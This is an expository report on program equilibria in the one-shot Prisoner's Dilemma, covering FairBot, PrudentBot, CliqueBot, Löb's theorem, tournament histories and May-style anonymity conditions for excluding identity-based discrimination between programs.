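# Identity-based discrimination between cooperating programs and how to exclude it formally

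## Programs that read each other's code, and what counts as identity

In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program reads its opponent's source code and then outputs an action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, first as a puzzle about rational players who know everything about each other, and later also as a model of software agents and institutions open to inspection. Their best-known finding is that two programs can cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where ordinary players who choose in secret would not.

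A program that can read its opponent's code can discriminate based on who the opponent is. For example, it can cooperate only with exact copies of itself, or only with files that contain an agreed word. It is hard to find a formal condition that excludes such discrimination but still lets a program respond to what its opponent does.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and the program game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma each of two players either cooperates (C) or defects (D) without seeing the other's choice. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, use these payoffs, with the row player's first in each cell:

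| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| D | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Defecting earns a player one unit more whatever the other does, 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates and 0 instead of −1 if the other defects. Two players who each follow their own interest therefore both defect and get 0, although both would get 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone. Caspar Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems, described the same game to Filan in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* as a choice between taking one dollar and giving the other player three. Subtracting one from each player's total gives the payoffs in the table.

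In the program game, X(Y) denotes the action that program X outputs when it receives the code of program Y. If one player submits X and the other submits Y, their actions are X(Y) and Y(X), and the table above gives their payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues require every admissible program to halt on every admissible opponent. They also require the admissible programs to include CooperateBot, which outputs C on any input, and DefectBot, which outputs D on any input. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The concept goes back to Tennenholtz's *Program equilibrium* (2004).

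Mutual defection is still an outcome of the program game, since two DefectBots form a program equilibrium. Better equilibria also exist, because the usual argument for defection fails. That argument relies on a feature of the ordinary game, where a player who switches from C to D doesn't change the other player's action. In the program game, a player who switches programs also changes the text that the opponent's program reads, which may change the opponent's action.

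To exploit this, a program usually has to mention itself. In the rule "cooperate if the opponent cooperates with me", something in the code has to stand for "me". A file cannot include a full copy of itself, since the copy would need a copy inside it, and so on. Programmers avoid this problem with a technique called quining. The program consists of instructions and data, and the data is a quotation of the instructions. The instructions rebuild the whole file by writing the data out twice, once bare and once in quotation marks. Kleene's recursion theorem shows that any computable rule about a program's own text can be implemented this way, and the diagonal lemma is the corresponding result for formulas of arithmetic. The earliest cooperating program in this literature, CliqueBot, needs only this kind of self-reference. It compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates on an exact match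 and defects otherwise. It relies on a point Tennenholtz stressed, that code can serve both as a set of instructions and as a file that another program can read and compare.

### Provability and Löb's theorem

A program that responds to its opponent's conduct has to find out what the opponent will do. The obvious method is to run the opponent's code, but if the opponent does the same, neither run ends. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, mentions one fix, which is to give each program a small probability of acting without simulating, so that the chain of simulations stops. The other method, which most of the formal results rely on, is to search for a proof about the opponent instead of simulating it.

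The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. PA's formulas are only about numbers, but Gödel numbering codes every formula, program and proof as a number. "There is a proof of P" then becomes a statement about numbers, which logicians abbreviate □P. This statement is a sentence in PA's own language and can appear as a step in a PA proof, whereas PA ⊢ P is a claim about PA made from outside the system.

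Anyone who trusts PA will accept that if PA proves P, then P is true. One might expect PA to prove the corresponding sentence, □P → P, for every P. It does not. Löb's theorem, from 1955, describes exactly when it does:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if P has a proof, then P" only when it also proves P. When P is a contradiction, written ⊥, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA proved its own consistency, it would prove a contradiction.

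The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) retells the proof in words for two cooperating programs. The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence ψ that PA proves equivalent to □ψ → P. Any proof of ψ can be extended to a proof of P, and PA can verify this, so PA proves □ψ → □P. The theorem's hypothesis is that PA proves □P → P, so PA also proves □ψ → P. Since this is equivalent to ψ, PA proves ψ. It therefore also proves □ψ, and P follows.

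PA cannot prove some facts about programs that slightly stronger systems can. PA easily proves that DefectBot always defects, but it does not prove that PA contains no proof of DefectBot cooperating. An inconsistent system proves everything, so a PA proof that some sentence has no proof in PA would also prove that PA is consistent, which PA cannot do if it is consistent. PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, does prove that PA contains no proof of DefectBot cooperating. PA+2 adds the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and in general PA+(n+1) adds the axiom that PA+n is consistent.

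### FairBot and PrudentBot

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, built their programs from these materials. FairBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot:

FairBot(X) = C if and only if PA ⊢ [X(FairBot) = C].

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects in the same match. CooperateBot is exploitable. FairBot is unexploitable, assuming that PA proves only true statements about what programs output. If FairBot cooperates with X, then PA has a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, so X does cooperate, and FairBot never receives the payoff of −1.

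The outcome is harder to see when FairBot meets FairBot. Each cooperates only if there is a proof that the other does. Mutual cooperation looks consistent, though circular. The online post *Inside the mind of a fair player cooperating* points out that mutual defection also looks consistent, because each defects if it is possible that the other defects. Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict the outcome for a version of FairBot with a limit on proof length. After about five minutes of discussion, around 95% predicted defection.

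They were wrong. Let FairBot₁ and FairBot₂ be two versions of FairBot with different source code. Let A be the sentence "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B the sentence "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁".

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) and PA ⊢ (□B → A). Both come straight from the code. FairBot₂ cooperates if PA proves that FairBot₁ cooperates with it, which is what □A expresses, and the same holds the other way round.
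2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). This joins the two halves of line 1.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). A proof of a conjunction contains a proof of each part.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This chains line 3 to line 2.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B in the place of P.

So PA proves that both programs cooperate, each program's search finds the proof it needs, and both cooperate. Nobody has to agree on a shared program text beforehand. Barasz and colleagues note that the two FairBots may use different programming languages, Gödel numberings and even formal systems, provided the systems share a common core strong enough to carry out the five-line proof. One can search in PA+1 while the other searches in PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and they still cooperate.

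Löb's theorem does not produce mutual defection by the same route, because FairBot acts on a proof of cooperation and defects by default. Critch and colleagues also examined the reverse program, CUPOD ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). Two copies of CUPOD with a large enough limit on proof length defect against each other, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. This happens because the self-fulfilling prediction is now one of defection.

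The post on fair players offers a less mysterious way to explain the result. Say that a player betrays another if it defects even though there is a proof that the other cooperates with it. The post redefines a fair player as one that defects if and only if no proof rules out that its opponent betrays it. If there is a proof that the opponent cooperates, that proof rules out betrayal, so the fair player cooperates. A fair player therefore never betrays anyone, and two players who can each prove that the other is fair cooperate. Löb's theorem is still needed, however, to prove that the two definitions of fairness are equivalent.

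Two FairBots also form a program equilibrium, in which they earn 2 each. A player who switches to a program that defects against FairBot earns 0, because FairBot is unexploitable and so defects too. A player who switches to another program that cooperates earns at most 2.

FairBot has one trait that its designers disliked. It cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 where 3 was available at no risk. Barasz and colleagues compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but will not. On a suitable payoff table the virus "cooperates", and few people would feel bound to go out and infect their friends in return. Their second program, PrudentBot, adds a test. It cooperates with X if and only if

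PA ⊢ [X(PrudentBot) = C] and PA+1 ⊢ [X(DefectBot) = D].

PrudentBot cooperates only if the opponent provably cooperates with it and provably defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second test. FairBot passes, but only because PrudentBot runs that search in the stronger system, PA+1. FairBot defects against DefectBot because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, and PA+1 can prove that no such proof exists, while PA cannot. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot for the same reason, so it could not cooperate with itself if it ran both searches in PA. Once the second test is passed, mutual cooperation between PrudentBot and FairBot, or between two PrudentBots, depends only on the circular dependence in lines 1 to 5, which Löb's theorem resolves. PrudentBot is unexploitable by the same argument as FairBot, since its first condition is the same as FairBot's.

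The table gives the row program's payoff in every match among the four. The actions follow from the theorems of Barasz and colleagues, and the numbers come from the payoffs above.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A program that searched through all PA proofs would never halt when no suitable proof exists. Barasz and colleagues therefore treat their agents as formulas of arithmetic that are true or false, and ignore running time. A version that could in principle be run searches only proofs of up to k characters. Critch and colleagues call it DUPOC(k), for "defect unless proof of cooperation". A bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that two copies cooperate once k is large enough. According to Levine, how large k must be is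 still an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked the cooperation result, along with many others, in the proof-verification language Lean.

### Features that can give an opponent away

FairBot checks only how its opponent behaves in the current match. Other programs check other things about an opponent, and at least five features can be used to identify it.

The plainest form of identity is a program's exact text. CliqueBot rewards one particular text, and a program could instead punish one. Duclaux and colleagues define CupodTrollBot, which cooperates with every opponent except the one whose code is exactly that of their version of CUPOD. Barasz and colleagues conclude more generally that a program can reward or punish others for "any arbitrary feature of their code".

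Checking for an inserted marker takes less computation than checking for a whole file, and the check still works if the rest of the code changes. Oesterheld gives the deliberately silly example of a program that cooperates if the fifth character of the opponent's code is an "a". Filan recalls a real tournament in which many entrants' programs cooperated if they found a string meant to signal "I will cooperate with you". A marker is also easy to copy, so its presence may not indicate what a program will do.

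Identity can also mean a player's name or position, such as who submitted the program or whether it plays the rows or the columns of the payoff table. A program in the basic game receives only code, but a game can also supply such a label. In practice, a label may be the only information available. Duclaux and colleagues consider agents that know little more about each other than that they come from the same company or the same family of AI models.

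Conduct toward third parties is a less obvious entry on the list, since it is conduct. PrudentBot treats FairBot and CooperateBot differently, although both cooperate with it, because of how they would act in a hypothetical match against DefectBot. The online post *yet more modal combat* raises the objection that this test places the opponent in a world where DefectBot's code has replaced PrudentBot's, and that the opponent may respond to the oddity of the situation. The post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* makes a related point about tests against naive programs, which is that an opponent that can see which program it is playing can tell the test from the real game and act differently. The conduct recorded in the test may then itself be a response to the identity of the stand-in.

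Finally, opponents differ in how strong or how long a proof about them must be. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with CUPOD. With a proof limit of 10 characters, it cooperates with DefectBot because no proof of DefectBot's defection is that short; with a limit of a billion, it finds the proof and defects. Similarly, DUPOC(k) defects against an opponent that does cooperate if the opponent's code is too complicated for a proof of length k. Although DUPOC's code mentions no name or program text, it can treat two opponents with identical conduct differently because one is easier to reason about, which depends on how its author happened to write it.

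### Identity and conduct

The literature has no settled definition that separates legitimate grounds for treating opponents differently from illegitimate ones. Oesterheld told Filan that the robustness researchers want from these programs, their indifference to spaces and semicolons, is still an intuitive notion without a formal solution concept. This report therefore defines identity-based discrimination informally, as treating two opponents differently because of a feature that marks who they are rather than how they act toward the deciding program. The term is neutral, since there may be a good reason to discriminate in this sense. CliqueBot's author, for example, gets safe cooperation from a single comparison.

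A mechanical test that compares only actions cannot capture the word "because" in the definition. Suppose the test says that a program P discriminates by identity whenever there are opponents X and Y that take the same action against P while P takes different actions against them. This flags CliqueBot, which cooperates with its copy and defects against CooperateBot, although both cooperate with it. It also flags PrudentBot and FairBot. To see why it flags FairBot, consider an agent that cooperates with everyone if PA is consistent and defects otherwise. If PA is consistent, this agent always cooperates, just as CooperateBot does, but PA cannot prove that it will, so FairBot defects against it while cooperating with CooperateBot. The test is therefore too blunt, since it does not separate FairBot from CliqueBot.

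Inspecting the code for the cause does not settle the matter either, as two rewritings of CliqueBot show. The first has different text but still compares its opponent's text with that of the *original* CliqueBot, so it takes the same action as the original against every opponent. When the two meet, the rewriting cooperates because the original's text matches, and the original defects because the rewriting's text does not. The original gets 3 and the rewriting gets −1. The original treats the rewriting worse than it would treat an exact copy, and since the two behave identically, this discrimination is based only on identity.

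The second rewriting keeps the original's rule but reorders the clauses, so that it defects if the opponent's text differs from its own and otherwise cooperates. As Filan remarked to Oesterheld, the two programs behave differently, even though a human reader would see the same policy in both. The original cooperates with the original, while the rewriting defects against it. So when the original defects against this rewriting, its opponent is defecting too, and FairBot would have done the same. A defender of CliqueBot can call that a fair response to the opponent's conduct.

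In both matches the original CliqueBot ran the same line of code, and the comparison failed for the same reason. Judged by outcome, one defection is arbitrary and the other is reciprocal, but neither was caused by the opponent's conduct. These programs respond to text, so a difference in text became a difference in behaviour. Any rule that lets programs respond to behaviour will therefore let them respond indirectly to some differences in text.

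A formal condition must therefore prevent a program's decision from depending on the other program's identity, while still letting it depend on the other program's conduct. It must forbid the original CliqueBot to treat the first rewriting worse than it treats a copy of itself, but allow FairBot to cooperate with CooperateBot and defect against DefectBot.

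## Programs that test the opponent's text

The most direct way for a program to discriminate by identity is to compare its opponent's text with a text or pattern that the program's author chose in advance. The program cooperates only if the two match, and it does not predict the opponent's action.

### CliqueBot and its equilibrium

CliqueBot is the simplest program of this kind:

```
CliqueBot(Y):
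    if the text of Y is identical to the text of this program:
        return C
    otherwise:
        return D
```

Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits McAfee (1984) and Howard (1988) with the first versions of CliqueBot, and Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004) with later ones. Barasz and colleagues named it after the "clique" of the program's own copies.

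McAfee and Howard relied on quining. Tennenholtz's programs don't need it, because in his model one computer holds both players' files and each program can compare them directly. His programs contain no loops, so they always halt. His example of a dilemma is two programmers who each decide whether to open their private disk space to public use.

Two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 2. If one player switches to a different text, Z, the comparison fails and CliqueBot defects whatever Z does. The player who switched then gets 0 if Z defects and −1 if Z cooperates, so neither player can gain by switching. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which cooperate in return.

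This proof needs no assumption about Peano Arithmetic and no knowledge of how Z works. The equilibrium is also stricter than FairBot's, from which a player can sometimes deviate without loss. When both players use the same CliqueBot, a player who switches to any other text loses at least 2, even if the only change is an extra space. This penalty deters players from switching once they have chosen the same text, but it doesn't help them choose it. There are infinitely many versions of CliqueBot, each in equilibrium with its own copy, and any two different versions defect against each other.

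### Which payoffs a text test can sustain

In game theory, a folk theorem describes the payoffs that players can sustain by threatening to punish anyone who departs from an agreed plan. The usual folk theorems concern repeated games, where punishment comes in later rounds. Tennenholtz proved one for games played only once. In his version, comparing the programs' texts reveals a departure before anyone acts, so punishment can come in the same round.

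The theorem uses two conditions on a list of payoffs, one payoff for each player. The payoffs are feasible if the players can produce them by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. They are individually rational if each player i gets at least the minimax value

v_i = min over the others' strategies of (max over i's own strategies of i's payoff),

which is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold player i when i responds as well as possible. The theorem states that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly the feasible and individually rational ones.

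To sustain a given target, all players submit the same program. It stores each player's part in the target and, for each player i, the strategies with which the others would hold i to v_i. When it runs, it does the following:

1. It compares every other player's text with its own.
2. If player i's text differs, it plays its own part in the punishment of i.
3. If all the texts match, it plays its own part in the target.

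If everyone submits this program, the outcome is the target. If player i alone submits something else, the other programs detect the difference and hold i to v_i or less. The target gives i at least that much, so i gains nothing by switching.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with probability q. Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, so the row player expects 3q − p and the column player 3p − q. Each player can hold the other's expected payoff to at most 0 by defecting. The theorem therefore covers every p and q for which both expressions are at least 0. No program equilibrium gives a player less than 0, because either player can guarantee at least 0 by submitting DefectBot.

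Full cooperation, with 2 for each player, is one of these outcomes, but many are unequal. If the row player always cooperates and the column player cooperates half the time, the row player gets 0.5 and the column player 2.5. The row player can't do better, since any other text brings at most 0. Both players submit the same file, but it treats them differently because Tennenholtz's language also gives each program its player number as input, and the program uses that number to select its part. Identical texts therefore do not guarantee equal treatment if programs also have access to their player numbers.

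Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, credits Kalai and colleagues with extending the theorem to correlated play, where players can coordinate their random choices, for example with a shared coin. Correlation adds no new payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, because the effect of cooperating on each player's payoff does not depend on what the other player does.

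### Approved lists and markers

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own. Barasz and colleagues describe a patched version that carries a list of approved source codes and cooperates with any opponent on the list. Two different programs cannot each quote the other in full, but they can generate the approved texts by quining or from a general pattern.

Nakayama formalised this idea in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* (2000). Because a self-recognising program cannot cooperate with even a slightly different one, he replaced "identical to me" with "kin to me", where kinship can be any relation that sorts programs into separate classes and that an algorithm can check. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program with this rule exists.

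Nakayama also found two limits. First, for every kinship-recognising program there is a self-sacrificing program, which cooperates with the kin even though they defect against it. In the simplest case, this is a rewritten version of CliqueBot that still compares its opponents with the original's text. Second, a kinship-recognising program cannot recognise the members of other kinship classes, so two cliques can follow the same policy of favouring their own kin without any general way to detect this.

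A marker string admits even more programs than a list, because any file that contains the string passes. Exact matching, approved lists and markers all have the same form. Let S be a set of texts such that an algorithm can check whether any given text is in S. Let P be a program whose own text is in S and that cooperates with exactly those opponents whose text is in S. For CliqueBot, S contains only CliqueBot's own text. For a marker, S contains every text that includes the marker. A similarity test, which accepts any text close enough to a reference text, also defines such a set.

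Two copies of P form a program equilibrium if and only if every program in S cooperates with P. This condition is derived here from the payoff table and does not come from the cited papers. If some program in S defects against P, a player can switch to it and get 3 instead of 2. If every program in S cooperates with P, a player who switches to another program in S still gets 2, and one who switches to a program outside S gets at most 0.

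CliqueBot meets this condition automatically. A list meets it if the author has checked that every listed program cooperates in return, as Barasz and colleagues advise. A marker alone does not meet it, because anyone can put the marker in a comment in DefectBot and get a payoff of 3. Keeping the marker secret helps only until someone outside the group learns it. CliqueBot doesn't need secrecy, because an imitator who copies the whole file also copies its behavior.

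A marker made of working code might let programs differ elsewhere, as an ordinary marker does, and still protect them from imitators, as requiring an exact copy does. In 2013 a participant on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, suggested that programs share their first 117 characters. This shared code would cooperate with any opponent that began with the same characters, and each author could add any strategy after it to use against other opponents. An imitator that copied the marker would also copy the instruction to cooperate. Another participant objected that a file might contain the shared characters but change their effect, for instance by redefining TRUE as FALSE.

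### Two incompatible cliques

Suppose that 80% of a large population plays one version of CliqueBot, A, and the other 20% plays a version B that differs from A by one space. Each player meets opponents at random. A player using A gets 2 in the 80% of matches where it meets another A and 0 in the rest, so it averages 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. A player using B averages 0.2 × 2 = 0.4. The population averages 1.36, although everyone would get 2 if all the files were identical.

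A single newcomer's earnings depend on whether its author knows one of the two texts:

| Newcomer's program | Against A | Against B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of A | 2 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Copy of B | 0 | 2 | 0.4 |
| Another version of CliqueBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| FairBot | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| CooperateBot | −1 | −1 | −1 |

FairBot gets a payoff of zero because both cliques defect against any text but their own. FairBot cooperates with any program that provably cooperates with it, but comparing the texts is enough to prove in PA that the cliques will defect. FairBot therefore finds no proof of cooperation and defects too. Oesterheld notes the same mutual defection between CliqueBot and each of the more flexible programs he examined.

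These incentives favour the larger clique. A member of B who learns A's text can switch to it and earn 1.6 instead of 0.4. A member of A who switches to FairBot earns 0 instead of 1.6, even if all of A's members would prefer a population in which everyone cooperates.

FairBots earn more as their share of the population grows. If they make up a share f of the population and the cliques keep their 80:20 ratio in the remainder, a FairBot earns 2f, a member of B earns 0.4(1 − f) and a member of A earns 1.6(1 − f). FairBots overtake B once they exceed one sixth of the population, and they overtake A at four ninths. FairBots resemble a third clique from the outside, but theirs is easier to join. Suppose ten groups of newcomers, each 1% of the population, write their programs independently. If each group writes its own version of CliqueBot, its members earn 0.02 on average. If each writes its own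 version of FairBot, all ten groups cooperate with one another and earn 0.2.

### What happened in tournaments

Programmers have tried text tests in several contests where entries could read each other's code. Alex Mennen ran one on LessWrong in 2013. Each entry was a single function, written in Scheme, that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to return C or D. Every entry played one round against every other entry but not itself, and the highest total won half a bitcoin. The rules allowed one entry per person and forbade entrants to copy each other's code, which left little room for cliques of identical programs, though entrants could still discuss how their programs behaved.

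According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries, with 39, 38 and 36 points, all ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Luck had a large effect in a single run. Three CooperateBots that one commenter described as identical scored 24, 26 and 28. When another commenter ran the contest 100 more times, the official winner came third on average, and an entry that had originally scored 33 came first.

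One entry in that contest shows how a marker test can fail without any attempt at imitation. It cooperated with a rival because the rival's code contained the word "quine". The word was there because the code checked whether opponents could reproduce their own text properly, and the rival defected in every match. The entry also cooperated with a plain DefectBot, because that program's code contained none of the words "quine", "eval" and "thread". The entry finished last in both the official run and the average of the 100 repeats.

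After the contest, another entrant, whose program had tried to recognise itself, advised anyone who later played against the same pool of programs to put the marker "LightninRoy" in their source. This advice was equally useful to cooperators and defectors.

The contest that Filan described in his interview with Oesterheld took place on Manifold, a prediction-market site where people could bet on which program would win. Entrants wrote very short JavaScript programs, and programs that ran too long faced disqualification. These limits explain why so many entrants used marker strings. Filan thought such tests did not quite make sense on reflection but were better than nothing for authors who could not fit a proper analysis into a few characters. Each person could submit up to three programs. Filan realised only afterwards that an entrant could have submitted two programs that cooperated with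 the third and defected against everyone else, and then bet on the third. The first two programs would need only an approved list containing the third.

Oesterheld recalled an earlier contest that he thought was won by a program whose code contained the right words but which defected anyway. If he meant the 2013 contest, the published results do not support his memory, because the winner ignored its opponents' source code. His description better fits the defector that benefited from the "quine" test.

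### The clone alliance of 2020

The Darwin Game, held on LessWrong in 2020, offered more opportunity for alliances. Programs played each other in pairs for 100 turns, each choosing a whole number from 0 to 5 every turn. If the two numbers added up to 5 or less, each program scored its own number. Otherwise, neither scored. This is a bargaining game rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also rewards coordination, since a pair does best when one plays 2 and the other plays 3. Programs that scored well had more copies in the next round. Players with established accounts could coordinate outside the game, and programs could read each other's code. Of the 54 entries, 21 were simple programs by the host, who writes as lsusr.

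Ten players agreed to use a template by a player called Vanilla_cabs. Each program built on it, or clone, compared its opponent's code with its own and cooperated fully with other clones. Each player could fill one section freely, but the template would not run that section until round 90. The players expected that by then the clones would have eliminated everyone else and would compete among themselves. The clones used their free sections to settle which of them would play 3 first without wasting turns on coordination. Toward outsiders, they were fairly accommodating until round 10 and then became steadily greedier until round 60.

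Eight of the ten players submitted clones and one submitted nothing. The tenth, Multicore, submitted an imitation called EarlyBirdMimicBot. The template used a standard Python function to split the opponent's file into lines, and this function treats a rare control character as the end of a line, although the Python interpreter does not. Multicore placed the character inside a comment, so the clones' check and the interpreter divided the file differently. The check accepted the file as a clone, while the interpreter ran Multicore's own strategy. Vanilla_cabs had anticipated betrayal and deliberately left a different weakness in the template to see which members would report it. Only one of the early members reported it.

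*The Darwin Game* (2020) reports that EarlyBirdMimicBot won the official run. It took the lead between rounds 21 and 40 and outlasted every other program. All the clones died out before round 90, so their authors' own strategies never ran. *The Darwin Game* also reports that the eight clones died between rounds 42 and 60 in an unofficial run without one entry, which the host had disqualified by mistake.

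The imitator, EarlyBirdMimicBot, won because of how it treated outsiders, not by exploiting the clones directly. A commenter on the unofficial run explained that EarlyBirdMimicBot and the clones cooperated with each other, so each helped the other equally. But the clones lost points by fighting outsiders, while EarlyBirdMimicBot cooperated with them. Multicore observed in *The Darwin Game* that without critical mass, the clones' growing hostility would hurt them more than their opponents.

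The same arithmetic holds in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The clones were about 15% of the entries. If 15% of a population plays one version of CliqueBot and the rest play FairBot, the clique's members earn 0.3 on average and the FairBots 1.7. The clique won another unofficial run, but the game engine had several bugs. The official result comes from a single game among hobbyists' programs, so it is better evidence of how a clique can fail than of how often cliques fail.

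### Safety and brittleness

A text comparison takes time roughly proportional to the length of the file, always halts and requires no search for proofs. It also avoids the danger of hostile code, because it never runs the opponent's program. In the Darwin Game, an entry called MeasureBot exploited a rival that simulated its opponents. From inside the simulation, it replaced the rival's method of choosing moves with one that always returned 0. Multicore, whose program could also simulate, told readers of *The Darwin Game* that fear of such malware had made the program's criteria for simulating opponents extremely restrictive.

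Text tests also have the theoretical advantage that they can be used to prove Tennenholtz's folk theorem for any number of players, whereas Oesterheld notes that none of the more robust approaches he reviews suffices to prove it in general.

The main objection to text tests is that they are brittle. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots would defect against each other if their programmers had merely used different Gödel numberings, and they compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques". They also find a list of approved opponents unsatisfying, because all the reasoning about whom to include happens outside the program. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) likewise calls the equilibria behind the folk theorem "very brittle".

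How much this brittleness matters depends on how the players arrive at their programs. Two players who can talk beforehand can agree on a file, as Oesterheld acknowledged to Filan. Identical files also arise without agreement because people routinely run many copies of one program, such as GPT-4, which was Oesterheld's example. Brittleness matters most when authors write independently or at different times, since their programs may defect over a difference of a single space even if both authors want to cooperate.

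CliqueBot's test is safe because a file that matches its own in every character also behaves the same way. A looser test could ignore spaces and comments, or accept files with a section of free code, but its safety would then depend on whether the part it ignores can change what the program does. The people who wrote the clones believed they had settled this question for their template, but one control character in a comment proved them wrong.

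## Anonymity and neutrality as conditions on programs

In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May used two conditions, anonymity and neutrality, to characterise majority rule in voting. Anonymity forbids a voting rule to depend on who cast which vote, and neutrality forbids it to favour an option because of its label. Both look promising for excluding identity-based discrimination between programs. No published work on program games appears to state the two together, so the definitions below adapt May's. Results about them without a named source are derived in this report.

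### May's theorem

May considered n voters and two options, x and y. Write a vote for x as +1, a vote for y as −1 and an abstention as 0. A voting rule f turns every possible list of votes into +1, −1 or 0, where 0 is a tie. May imposed three conditions:

- Anonymity: if the voters exchange votes among themselves, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every vote is reversed, the result is reversed, so f(−v₁, …, −vₙ) = −f(v₁, …, vₙ).
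- Positive responsiveness: if x wins or ties and then one voter moves toward x, x wins.

Simple majority is the only rule that meets all three conditions. Anonymity means that the result depends only on how many votes each option has. If x and y have equally many, reversing every vote doesn't change the counts, so the result stays the same. But neutrality requires the reversal to change the result's sign, so f = −f and the result must be 0. Positive responsiveness then means that one extra vote for x makes x win, and that further votes for x can't undo this. The same holds for y by neutrality.

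Anonymity is an invariance condition, because renaming the voters leaves the result unchanged, whereas neutrality is an equivariance condition, because renaming the options renames the result along with them.

Voters and options are separate in an election, but in a program game the opponent resembles both. Its code is the evidence for the decision, as a vote is, and the decision also favours or harms the opponent. The deciding program has two further options, C and D. Each of May's conditions can therefore be translated in more than one way.

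### Anonymity over positions

Suppose a program X receives its position i in the game (1 for the row player, 2 for the column player) and its opponent's code Y, and let X(i, Y) be its action. The program is anonymous over positions if X(1, Y) = X(2, Y) for every opponent Y.

The basic program game meets this condition because its programs receive only code. Tennenholtz's version does not, because a shared file can use the player number to give the two players unequal roles. Under position anonymity, two players who submit the same file cooperate with the same probability p. Each then expects 3p − p = 2p, so a shared file cannot produce unequal expected payoffs.

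Under position anonymity, two different files can still give the players unequal payoffs. Suppose file A always cooperates with file B, B cooperates with A half the time, and both defect against any other text. An extension of Kleene's recursion theorem to pairs of programs allows each file to refer to the other. The player who submits A gets 0.5 and the player who submits B gets 2.5. Neither can gain by submitting another text, because the opponent would then defect and the payoff would be at most 0. The unequal roles now depend on the submitted text instead of the player number.

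### Anonymity over programs

A renaming σ replaces every program text with a program text, one to one, so that no two programs end up with the same text. One example swaps the variable names x and y in every file. For a program P, there are two conditions to consider:

- Invariance: P(σ(Y)) = P(Y) for every opponent Y. Only the opponent is renamed.
- Equivariance: σ(P)(σ(Y)) = P(Y) for every opponent Y. Everything is renamed together.

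CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, fails invariance but passes equivariance. To see why it fails invariance, suppose its code uses the variable x but not y. The renamed version uses y, so the original CliqueBot defects against it, although it would have cooperated with an exact copy. CliqueBot passes equivariance because a one-to-one renaming never makes two different texts equal or two equal texts different. The renamed CliqueBot cooperates with its own copies and defects against every other program, just as the original did.

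Equivariance thus permits cliques, but guarantees that a clique would keep its privileges under another name. A program with a list of approved texts also passes if the renaming changes the texts quoted in the list, but fails if the renaming leaves them alone, even though the program discriminates by identity in both cases.

If σ can be any permutation of the programs, equivariance even allows CliqueBot while excluding FairBot. When σ leaves P's own text unchanged, equivariance requires P(σ(Y)) = P(Y). Any two opponents other than P can be swapped by such a σ, so P must treat all opponents alike, except possibly a copy of itself. Only four rules remain: always cooperate, always defect, cooperate only with copies, and cooperate with everyone except copies. CliqueBot follows the third, but FairBot follows none of them because it treats CooperateBot and DefectBot differently.

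Invariance under every permutation is stricter still, because it forces P to take the same action against every opponent. For any two opponents Y and Z, let σ swap them and leave all other programs alone. Invariance then gives P(Z) = P(σ(Y)) = P(Y). The condition excludes CliqueBot, but it leaves only programs that behave like CooperateBot or DefectBot. If both players must choose from these, the program game becomes the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome.

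A useful invariance condition therefore has to restrict the permitted renamings. If any two permitted renamings can be combined and each can be reversed, they sort the programs into classes, where two programs share a class if a permitted renaming turns one into the other. P is invariant exactly when it takes the same action toward any two programs in the same class. The choice of permitted renamings determines which differences between programs count as mere differences of identity.

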